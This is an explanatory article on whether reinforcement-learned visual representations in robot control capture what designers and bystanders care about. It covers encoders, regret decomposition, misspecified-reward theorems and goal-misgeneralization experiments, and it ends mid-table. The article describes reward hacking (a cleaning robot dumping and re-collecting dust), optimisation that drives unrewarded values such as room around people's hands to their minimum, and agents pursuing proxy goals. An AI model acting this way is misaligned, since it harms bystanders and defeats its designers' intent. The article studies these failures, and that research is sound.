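# Do visual representations learned by reinforcement learning stay aligned with designers' intent and people's interests in robot control?

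## How a robot's visual representation is learned and what it should be aligned with

Visual reinforcement learning trains robots to act from camera images. The robot tries something, a person or program gives the result a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's neural network so that later attempts score higher. The network compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the robot's movements from that list. Information about the scene that the list leaves out cannot affect what the robot does.

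Alignment here means that the representation, a list of numbers, captures what it should. What it should capture depends on whose interests count. The people who built the robot had a purpose in mind when they wrote its reward, but the people who use it or sit near it care about things the builders may never have considered. Reward training doesn't directly optimize the representation for what either group wants. It adjusts the numbers to help predict and collect reward, which is based on someone's short summary of the task.

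### From camera image to arm movement

A robot arm might clear cups from a table where someone may be resting a hand. At each moment, one part of its network, the encoder, turns the camera image into the representation. Another part, the policy, turns the representation into an action, such as a small movement of each joint. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained an early network of this kind, with 92,000 parameters, to map raw images directly to motor torques. Until then, practical systems had often needed hand-built vision components.

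Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, gave their simulated robots stacks of three colour frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, so that the input showed motion as well as position. Their encoder compressed the 63,504 numbers in each stack to 50. A hand at the edge of such an image might cover a few dozen pixels, and nothing guarantees that any of the 50 numbers will depend on those pixels.

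The encoder's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start out random. In the algorithm that Yarats and colleagues used, reward reaches those weights through a further network, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After the fact, the algorithm works to reduce the squared error of that prediction:

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

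Here $Q(s,a)$ is the prediction, $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 for lifting the nearest cup. The arm lifts it and receives a reward of 1, the estimated value of the next situation is 1.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The prediction should have been $1 + 0.99 \times 1.5 = 2.485$, so it was 0.485 too low. The algorithm uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight in the critic and the encoder beneath it to shrink that error, then adjusts them all slightly. After enough repetitions, the encoder separates images that lead to different amounts of reward.

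If points depend only on cups, and the hand never blocks one, two images that differ only in the hand lead to the same reward. Treating them alike adds no error to the critic's predictions, so no correction pushes the encoder to tell them apart, though it may do so by accident because random weights respond to many things. If the designers subtract points whenever the arm touches a person, the hand begins to predict reward, and corrections push the encoder to distinguish the two images.

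In principle, the policy's corrections could also update the encoder. Yarats and colleagues found that this made results worse, because the policy and critic share the encoder's image-processing layers, and changing those layers to suit the policy also altered the critic's predictions. They blocked the policy's corrections, so the encoder in their system learns about the task only through the prediction of reward.

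### Four training routes

Reward alone is a poor training signal for vision. In experiments by Yarats and colleagues, a simulated two-legged walker that learned from pixels and reward scored 33, while the same algorithm scored 974 when it received joint positions and speeds directly. The reward is one number per time step, which carries very little information about what is in an image. Physical robots can learn this way with enough attempts. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, which learned grasping from over 580,000 real grasps. *SpeedTuning* (2026), on making robot policies run faster, still describes learning a complex policy from scratch as requiring extensive real-world interaction.

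An auxiliary task gives the encoder more to learn from. Yarats and colleagues added a decoder, a network that tries to redraw the camera image from the 50 numbers, and trained the encoder on the redrawing error as well as the critic's error. Scores rose to match the best methods of the time. Simple weighted sums of the encoder's numbers could also recover the positions and speeds of a simulated cheetah's body, which was much harder with an encoder trained on reward alone. For the cup-clearing arm, redrawing creates some pressure to keep information about the hand even when the reward omits it. But that pressure depends on how many pixels the hand fills, regardless of how much the hand matters, so the encoder might well discard a fingertip and keep a patterned tablecloth.

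Engineers can also take an encoder that someone else trained on ordinary photographs, freeze it, and train only a small policy on top. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) note that methods that learn within hours on real robots typically train small policies on standard pretrained image encoders such as ResNet. When the encoder stays frozen, reward changes only how the policy uses the representation, not the representation itself.

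The remaining route, which is the longest, produces a vision-language-action model (VLA). It starts from a large network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. Engineers then train the network to reproduce recorded demonstrations, in which people steer the robot by remote control. This imitation learning involves no reward. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, if at all.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence used at the company Physical Intelligence. The team started with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, attached an 860-million-parameter "action expert" to generate movements, and pretrained the combined model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each target task, they added more demonstrations and then let the robot practise, with people sometimes taking over to correct it. A person marked each attempt as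 a success or a failure, and a fixed rule turned that mark into a reward: minus 1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large penalty at the end of a failure.

Their algorithm uses this reward to label training data, whereas the critic's error above changed the weights directly. A separate network learns to predict future reward, and the algorithm uses its predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. The VLA then trains on all the recordings, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" among its inputs, and receives the positive label at run time. On espresso making and on folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Training blocks the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the model, but the rest still learns from the labelled actions because it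 must predict a coarser version of them. Reward can therefore influence this robot's encoder, but only indirectly and after web data and demonstrations have mostly shaped it.

According to *Action QFormer* (2026), training a VLA to output actions by imitation reshapes the representations it inherited from pretraining and can disrupt those that link words to objects. Research on the reinforcement learning stage has often focused on later parts of the model. For instance, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what that stage changes in the action expert.

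The routes can also be combined. Xu and colleagues froze a VLA, trained a small network to compress its internal features into a single vector, and used reinforcement learning to train only a lightweight policy and critic that take the vector as input. Success on a hard screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65% after at most a few hours of practice. The reward was again a person's judgment of success or failure.

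In 2026 imitation is what Xu and colleagues call the dominant paradigm for general-purpose manipulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. For a contest of 100 simulated household tasks, the team trained one VLA on 20,000 demonstrations, starting from a pretrained 2025 model that they describe as still widely used. The VLA represents the image from each of its three cameras as 256 vectors, which is far more than 50 numbers. Imitation tends to limit a robot to the quality of its demonstrations, so a growing number of groups add reinforcement learning afterwards. Small policies on pretrained encoders are useful for narrow, precise jobs. Encoders shaped by reward from the start seem to be used mainly in simulators, which matters a good deal for how far experiments on them generalize.

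A newer option may change this ordering. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the simulated robot through software tools on 14 tasks where the model had done better in trials. It averaged 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.108 for the VLA. If that approach spreads to real robots, the representation that matters will be inside a model that the robot's builders did not train.

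### Designers, users and bystanders

Designer intent is what the people who built the robot and wrote its reward meant it to do. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) point out that a designer can anticipate some of what a task requires, but the resulting specifications may not reflect the wishes of the other people the robot will meet. Breaking a few mugs is fine while a robot practises new grips in a laboratory, but less acceptable in a kitchen. One person may want coffee quickly and not mind a mess, while another would rather wait than have any spilled.

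People also want different things from the robot arm clearing the table. The designer wants it to remove the cups in reasonable time without breaking them. The user may want the half-full cup left alone. A visitor with a hand on the table wants not to be struck, and has probably never given the robot an instruction or a rating. If the designer thought only about cups, the robot can satisfy the designer completely and still strike the visitor. The success criteria that Amin and colleagues publish also focus on the task. An espresso attempt succeeds if the robot finishes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. A human judge could presumably fail an attempt in which the arm bumped someone, but no criterion mentions people nearby. This is reasonable enough for a controlled test station, but the omission matters more when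 the same kind of reward trains a robot for a home.

### Three faults behind one collision

If the arm hits the hand, the reason may be that the reward omitted the hand. When the reward subtracts 1 point per time step, a 20-step detour around the hand loses 20 points and gains none, so training favours the direct path unless contact makes the attempt fail. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) use the textbook case of a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust. Its best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. They trace the failure to a representation that includes the amount of dust collected but lacks other things the owner cares about, such as not adding dust to the floor. Such a representation is under-specific, meaning that it lacks features needed to act well.

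The collision can still happen when the reward is sound. Suppose the designers did penalise contact, but everyone at the training table was a technician in blue gloves. An encoder that responds to blue patches would then predict the penalty as well as one that responds to hands, and nothing in training would favour the second. The blue-patch encoder would fail in a home, where people's hands are bare. Blue is a spurious feature, a visual cue that correlates with reward in training but does not cause it. Representations that include such cues are over-specific. This one is also under-specific, because it encodes the glove but not the hand.

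An encoder can also represent the hand accurately without the policy using that information. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, found something close to this in vision-language models that play simple games and navigate simulated rooms. They trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a fact can be read from a frozen representation. In a card game where the model must build an equation equal to 12, probes recovered the card values from the vision encoder with at least 97.8% accuracy throughout training. Yet the model won 1.6% of games before reinforcement learning and 81% afterwards. Some of the early losses must have come from bad arithmetic or planning rather than failure to use the card values.

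Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model neglects visual information. Without changing any weights, they added a fixed bias to the untrained model that made its later layers attend more to the image. This alone recovered part of the improvement on questions about what the image showed, so the model had been underusing information it already had. None of this work involved a physical robot. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) also provides contrary evidence, reporting that reinforcement learning reshapes the representations in vision encoders rather than leaving them alone. The two results can both hold because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a representation can change while probe accuracy stays the same.

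The three faults look identical to the visitor but need different repairs. A missing penalty calls for a new reward, the blue gloves call for more varied training scenes, and a policy that disregards the hand needs further training on a representation that may already be good enough. Theorists formalise part of this division by separating recognition regret, the reward lost because of the encoder, from decision regret, the further reward lost because of the policy. Bobu and Peng warn that the robot may also have trouble telling a gap in its representation from noise in human behaviour. If the visitor pushes the arm away and the representation omits the hand, nothing the robot can represent explains the push.

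### A definition, and why it is hard to apply

Bobu and colleagues wanted a standard that would apply to any kind of robot representation. They set out four desiderata. The representation should capture everything relevant to the task as the human sees it. It should leave out what is irrelevant. Learning it should take little human time and effort, and people should be able to interpret it. They then express most of this in one score, where higher is better:

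$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The robot and the human observe the same situations $\mathbf{s}$ through different senses, as $\mathbf{o}_R$ and $\mathbf{o}_H$, and turn these observations into the representations $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$. $F$ is a linear map, so each of its outputs is a weighted combination of the numbers in $\phi_R$. The sum measures how far the best such map is from reproducing the human's representation. $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and the designer chooses $\lambda$, the penalty for each number.

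Suppose the visitor's view of the table has two features, whether a hand is there and whether a cup is there, each written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. That gives four possible scenes. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, four imaginary robots score as follows.

| What the robot's representation holds | Recovery error over four scenes | Numbers used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 1 | −4.1 |
| hand + cup, hand − cup | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
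| hand, cup, tablecloth colour | 0 | 3 | −0.3 |
| cup, hand × cup | 4 | 2 | −4.2 |

The cup-only robot has no information about the hand, so its best guess is 0, which is wrong by 1 in every scene. The robot that stores a sum and a difference does well because half the total of those two numbers gives the hand's value exactly, even though neither number represents the hand on its own. Storing the tablecloth colour adds a penalty of 0.1 and has no benefit.

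For the robot in the bottom row, multiplying its two numbers together gives the hand in every scene, but no weighted sum of them does, and it scores below the robot whose representation has no information about hands. Bobu and colleagues require linear maps because a more flexible map could take a great many human labels to fit, and sparing people that effort is one of their aims. But a policy network can multiply, so a robot with a bad score might still be fully careful around the visitor's hand.

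The formula also penalizes an irrelevant feature equally whether it is harmless or dangerous. It gives the hand no more weight than the cup unless $\phi_H$ already puts the hand on a larger scale, and with $\lambda$ above 4 the cup-only robot would score best. The formula has no separate term for interpretability; the argument is that a robot able to translate its representation into the human's can show people the translation. For several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning to the union of their representations, to each person's separately, or to some combination. The union would include both the visitor's hand and the designer's cups, but it would not settle how long the designer should have to wait for the sake of the hand.

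The hardest problem is that nobody can directly observe $\phi_H$, which in the visitor's case is two numbers. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes how researchers take measurements of a system, infer a representation from them, and compute an alignment score from it. Any error in the inference therefore carries over into the score. For robots, the measurements are mostly people's labels and answers to questions, and Bobu and Peng describe people as notoriously imprecise when asked for numerical labels. Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical solution to their own optimisation problem.

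The researchers did apply the score to data from earlier robot-arm experiments, with $\lambda$ at 0.0001. Features that experts taught one at a time matched the human representation better than raw observations did, though the advantage shrank when the taught features were noisy. Representations learned with human supervision also did better than those learned without it, given enough supervision. These results make asking people directly look promising. But the researchers specified the "human" representation themselves, as a ground truth of one to four features, so the experiments avoided the difficulty of working with a real visitor, whose representation is unknown.

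Matching a robot's features to people's is even harder with camera images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that most earlier work on this problem used hand-defined features or simple measurements such as positions. The study uses people's preferences to shape the visual representation itself. Related work replaces the formula above with a definition based on triplets, in which a person only has to judge which of two behaviours is more like a third.

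## Theory: what reward training keeps and discards

An encoder that squeezes 63,504 numbers into 50 has to give many different images almost the same representation. Some of these mergers cost the robot nothing, and reinforcement learning theory has a standard test for finding them, called bisimulation. Two situations may share a representation without loss if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chances of leading to each merged group of situations. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, state this condition formally. For situations $s$ and $t$ it amounts to

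$$r(s,a)=r(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad p(C\mid s,a)=p(C\mid t,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $p(C\mid s,a)$ is the total probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to a situation in the merged group $C$. Both equalities must hold for every action $a$ and every merged group $C$. The probabilities are summed over each group because it doesn't matter which of the group's situations the robot ends up in.

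### What the cup-clearing arm can afford to forget

Suppose two scenes have the same cups on the table, but only one has a visitor's hand near the edge. If the reward counts only cups and the hand is out of the arm's way, the two scenes pass the test and merge. They merge even though the visitor may withdraw the hand a moment later, because the resulting scene belongs to the same group. A robot can therefore clear cups perfectly with no trace of the hand in its representation.

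When the hand is between the arm and a cup, reaching straight ahead stalls the arm. Without the hand there, the same reach moves the cup, so the representation has to distinguish the two scenes. But it only needs to record an obstruction. If a bag of flour would stall the arm in exactly the same way, the representation can treat the hand and the flour as the same. It has to distinguish them if people tend to move their hands after a second or two, because waiting then clears the path when the obstruction is a hand but not when it is flour.

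A penalty for touching the hand also makes the representation distinguish the scenes, but it may make no finer distinctions than the penalty does. It can encode a child's hand and an adult's hand the same way if touching either brings the same penalty and both move alike.

Bisimulation tests which mergers are safe, but it is stricter than a good policy needs. It requires agreement on every action, including actions that no sensible policy would take. If the hand blocks only a clumsy route that the arm never uses, the two scenes fail the test, even though merging them would not make the best policy any worse. Mirror images also fail. Halvagal and colleagues use a two-by-two grid with a goal in one corner. The two squares beside the goal are mirror images, but moving right reaches the goal from one and moving up reaches it from the other, so the same action has different results. The broader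 theory of MDP homomorphisms merges the two squares by relabelling the actions.

Trained networks need not match any of these groupings exactly. They can keep details they don't need to earn reward. Halvagal and colleagues also found that different reinforcement learning algorithms merge different states.

### Dividing the loss between encoder and policy

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much reward a robot loses through its encoder and how much through its policy. Let $V(\rho,\pi)$ be the average total reward, with later rewards discounted, that a robot collects with encoder $\rho$ and policy $\pi$. The regret of a particular robot $(\rho_0,\pi_0)$ is how far it falls short of the best achievable value $V^*$:

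$$R = V^* - V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

Between these two values lies a third, the score of the best possible policy that has to work from the encoder $\rho_0$. It splits the regret into recognition regret and decision regret:

$$R^{\text{rec}} = V^* - \max_\pi V(\rho_0,\pi) \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_\pi V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

Recognition regret is the reward that no policy could recover with the current encoder. Decision regret is the additional reward that a better policy would have earned with the same encoder.

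Their worked example has three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the robot sees a noisy picture of the current number. The right action takes the robot from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 1. The wrong action always sends it to state 0. Only state 2 gives a reward, which is 1. A robot that starts in state 0 and always takes the right action reaches state 2 and then alternates between 1 and 2. With a discount of 0.9 per step, its total reward is $0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots = 4.263$.

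If the encoder outputs a random number 10% of the time, even the best policy gets a value of only 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the policy also picks a random action 10% of the time, the value drops to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312. Some of the encoder's mistakes, such as confusing 0 with 1, have no effect on the value because both numbers call for the same action.

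Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a real network, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate it by freezing the encoder and retraining the policy on top. They checked the method on a maze game and the Atari game Pong by introducing known faults. Nearly all the regret was decision regret when they forced the policy to act at random some of the time, and most of it was recognition regret when they blanked out random pixels.

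### Mazes and Pong with planted cues

Separating decision regret from recognition regret is most useful when a robot trained in one setting has to work in another. Hüyük and colleagues first retrain only the policy in the new setting and count the improvement as decision regret. They then train the whole network and count the further improvement as recognition regret. A representation is over-specific if most of the regret is decision regret, and under-specific if most of it is recognition regret.

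In their mazes, the player picks up a key, unlocks a door in a dividing wall and walks to a goal. During training, the door was always red at the north end of the wall, green in the centre and blue at the south end, so its colour indicated its location. In the test, every door was grey. The researchers also filtered the images to control what visual information each network received.

The Pong experiment used a fully predictable version of the game with an added progress bar that counted frames, so that a network could win by memorising when to move. It also showed decorative images beside the game, generated from the state of play. One test changed the starting moment without changing the bar, and another swapped the decorations. The table gives the average results, scaled so that the maximum regret is 1.

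| Test | What the network could see | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, grey doors | everything | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, grey doors | door location but not colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Maze, grey doors | colour but not door location | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Pong, new starting moment | everything | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
| Pong, new starting moment | progress bar only | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |
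| Pong, new decorations | game and decorations | 0.642 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| Pong, new decorations | game only | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

All of these networks performed almost perfectly in training, so their training scores did not predict the failures. Failure was almost certain in the rows where the filter removed the door's location or the game itself, since no encoder can recover what it never receives. The unfiltered networks are more informative because they could have relied on the features that mattered. Their encoders mostly kept those features, but they also kept the colour or the decorations. In the maze, two scenes with the same door location but different colours had very different representations, and the representations of grey scenes were unlike any from training. The policy acted badly on these unfamiliar representations, although they still largely contained the door's location.

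Hüyük and colleagues tested whether a smaller encoder would help by shrinking the maze representation in steps from 64 channels. Total regret did not improve. Decision regret fell, as they had hoped, but recognition regret rose, though only slightly down to 16 channels, because smaller encoders increasingly kept the colour and dropped the location. This is a problem for any measure of alignment that simply penalises size, as the score proposed by Bobu and colleagues does, because a smaller representation may leave out the wrong things. The mazes are tiny and results varied a good deal between runs, so the figure of 16 can't be applied to a robot's camera.

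### One arm, two scores

Hüyük and colleagues measure regret using the task's reward, but a designer and a visitor at the robot's table would score the same movement differently. In a hypothetical example, sweeping straight across to the cups gives a reward of 1, going around gives 0.9, and hitting a hand subtracts 5. A hand lies in the direct path in 10% of episodes. The robot's encoder does not register hands, and the robot always sweeps straight across.

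On the visitor's score, a robot that can see the hand would sweep when the path is clear and go round when it is not, averaging $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.9=0.99$. A robot that cannot see hands has to do the same thing every time. Always going round scores 0.9, and always sweeping scores $1-0.1\times5=0.5$. The recognition regret is therefore $0.99-0.9=0.09$, and the decision regret is $0.9-0.5=0.4$. The designer's reward omits the penalty, so sweeping always scores 1, no robot could do better, and both regrets are zero.

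Most of the visitor's loss counts as decision regret, even though the encoder has no information about hands, because a robot that can't see hands could still have taken the safe option of always going round. Sweeping is already the best policy under the designer's reward, so more training on that reward would not make the robot more cautious, and the repair has to start with the reward itself.

The division also depends on circumstances outside the encoder. In the table below, the encoder and the sweeping behavior stay the same while one circumstance changes at a time.

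| Whose score, and what changes | Best with sight of the hand | Best without | Always sweeping | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, hand in 10% of episodes | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Visitor, hand in 1% of episodes | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Visitor, hand in 10%, no way round, stopping earns 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Designer, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

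When hands appear in fewer than 2% of episodes, a robot that can't see them does best to sweep and accept the occasional collision, so the whole loss becomes recognition regret. The whole loss is also recognition regret when there is no safe route that works without looking. An engineer who took recognition regret as a direct measure of how much the encoder misses would get four different estimates for the same encoder. If the encoder did register the hand but the robot swept anyway, the first row would show a recognition regret of 0 and a decision regret of 0.49, and the number of collisions would be the same.

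### When the reward omits something people value

In that example the arm strikes the hand at a fixed rate, but under some conditions optimising an incomplete reward makes the outcome steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but a physical limit prevents all of them from rising together. The robot raises its reward step by step for as long as it can.

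If this process settles, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve one that the reward includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

For the arm, let $x$ be its clearing speed and $y$ the room it leaves around people. Neither can be negative, the physical limit is $x^2+y^2\le100$, and the person values the sum $x+y$. Suppose the arm starts with a speed of 5 and leaves 8.66 of room, for a total of 13.66, and the reward depends only on speed. Training first raises the speed to 7.07, which reduces the room to 7.07 but brings the total to its maximum of 14.14. A team that tested the arm at this point would conclude that the reward was working. Further training raises the speed to 10, which leaves no room and lowers the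 total to 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own example, a content recommender with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the reward included.

Under their main theorem, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means, loosely, that any large enough change to the world is either physically impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, ensure compactness. The converse of the theorem also holds, so without compactness, harm is not guaranteed.

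Several of the theorem's assumptions fit a table-clearing robot poorly. The model assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, but when a person's hand is nowhere near the cups, the robot can leave it room without slowing down, and the reward doesn't favour moving towards it. A weak motor or a force limit also limits the harm the arm can do, whatever its reward or representation. The theorem further assumes that optimisation runs to completion on a fixed reward, which is far from the case for a robot that learns from demonstrations and then practises for a few hours. The people who recorded the demonstrations presumably steered round one another's hands, and the robot may keep some of that habit after practice. But if the practice reward counts only cups, it favours any shortcut through the space around people's hands.

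This model has no encoder, so it doesn't directly imply anything about what the robot represents. But it is consistent with the earlier point about obstacles, because an arm that uses up the space around people for other gains would benefit from representing where they are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in reward is then a real gain for the person, but the robot has to keep track of things its reward omits, which they acknowledge is difficult when those attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward, each time choosing the attributes where a small change currently matters most. This yields steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. In their model, the person harmed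 by a poor reward can revise it. The visitor at the table can't, so the remedy depends on the designer noticing the visitor's trouble.

### Must a capable robot represent the hand anyway?

A more hopeful argument is that a sufficiently capable robot must understand its surroundings, including people, whatever its reward mentions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind. If an agent stays close to optimal under every local change to its environment, such as shifted objects or noise added to a measurement, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, a map of which things affect which and how strongly. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent, and for small shortfalls in performance its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

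Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment, such as classifying an image, so it excludes most of robotics. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and gives the example of a robot handling tools in an industrial plant.

The 2024 theorem requires the causal model to include only the causes of the agent's utility, and their causes in turn. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that to control an outcome under all kinds of disturbance, an agent must know what influences it, what influences those influences, and so on. At the table, the position of the hand affects whether the arm gets blocked, which affects how many cups it clears, so a robust arm must model the hand. But the visitor's pain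 is an effect of contact and has no influence on the cups, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to model it. Bisimulation gave the same result, with the hand kept as an obstacle.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from a different ability. Their agent can pursue many goals, each made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible. They show how to extract a model of the world from such an agent by offering it choices. For example, the agent might have to choose between two goals: sweep past the hand $n$ times with at most $k$ contacts, or do so with more than $k$ contacts. A competent agent picks whichever is likelier. Raising $k$ from zero and watching where its choice flips reveals roughly how often it expects contact. If the true probability of an outcome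 is $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ obeys

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles goals of 50 steps with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.064 if sweeping causes contact 10% of the time, so the agent must have some idea of the risk. If contact happens 1% of the time, the error can be as large as 0.021, more than the probability itself, so the agent could act as if contact never happened and still satisfy the theorem. Guaranteeing an error below 0.005 at that probability would take goals of about 880 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited skill or foresight may not need to learn rare transitions. Injuries to bystanders are probably among these.

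The bound is for the worst case. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agent mastered longer goals.

Other assumptions limit how the theorem applies to robots. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world, so it does not address what an encoder drops from an image. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out lasting injuries. The proof recovers an agent's predictions about contact by using goals that involve contact, and an arm that only clears cups has never had to show competence at those goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that optimize only for the immediate next step need no world model.

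Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the result also holds for agents that see only part of the world, and for agents that act partly at random, if the goals concern the real state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not model the underlying world. For example, an arm whose goal is a camera image of an empty table may never need to represent a hand outside the frame. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. The reward that Physical Intelligence used for its robots has such a penalty, subtracting a point for every time step.

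Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes good average performance instead of competence at every goal, and derives what the agent must remember. Suppose a box on the table may hide a hand. The camera image is the same either way, so the robot can tell the two cases apart only by remembering whether someone reached behind the box. If reaching there would meet resistance at least 90% of the time in one case and at most 10% in the other, a robot that treats both cases the same must bet wrongly in at least one. If 10% of the cases and questions in the evaluation are of this kind, Nayebi's bound implies that treating them the same lowers the average success rate by at least 4.4% of the best achievable rate. A strong average score is therefore evidence that the robot remembers the hand, but only if the evaluation includes such questions. Nayebi notes that no theorem can force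 an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, so leaving out such distinctions would not count as a defect.

These theorems are compatible with the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A robot could accurately predict contact with the hand and still push past it because its reward omits contact. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose.

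The theorems support training on a broad range of tasks. They depend on what an agent can do, not on how it learned, so they apply to a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained by imitation as well as to a network trained by reward. A robot that could reliably follow instructions such as "put the cup beside her hand without touching it", in many rooms and with many people, would need some internal distinction between touching and not touching. The household robots described so far are much less reliable than that, and a designer who wants the guarantee has to include people in the training tasks.

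## Simulated agents trained where a cue stands in for the goal

Adding people to the training scenes may not help much if they always appear in the same place. If the visitor always sits on the left during training, position can stand in for the hand, just as the blue gloves did. An arm that keeps away from the left side of the table avoids every contact penalty in training, but it could hit a visitor who sits on the right.

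Researchers have recreated this situation in video games, using the same design as the planted-cue mazes described earlier. They train an agent (a network that plays the game) in conditions where the goal always coincides with some other cue, then test it, without further training, in conditions where the two no longer coincide. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In goal misgeneralization, an agent acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

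### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A low test score can result from either lost skills or pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that falls into the first pit earns nothing, and so does one that clears every pit and then runs past the coin. The test can distinguish these cases because it still includes the cue, which the agent needs its skills to reach. An agent that dodges every enemy on the way to the cue has kept its skills but is not pursuing the intended goal.

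Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some destination, with a few random moves along the way, or it is following a fixed rule that links whatever is in front of it to a move. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable under the first explanation. They checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths imitating an agent that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for their trained agents they instead watched the behaviour and proposed a goal that would explain it.

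### Coins, cheese and keys

The agents played adapted versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent learned from pixels, usually on 100,000 levels, so it could not succeed by memorising routes.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Coin in a random reachable place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
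| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

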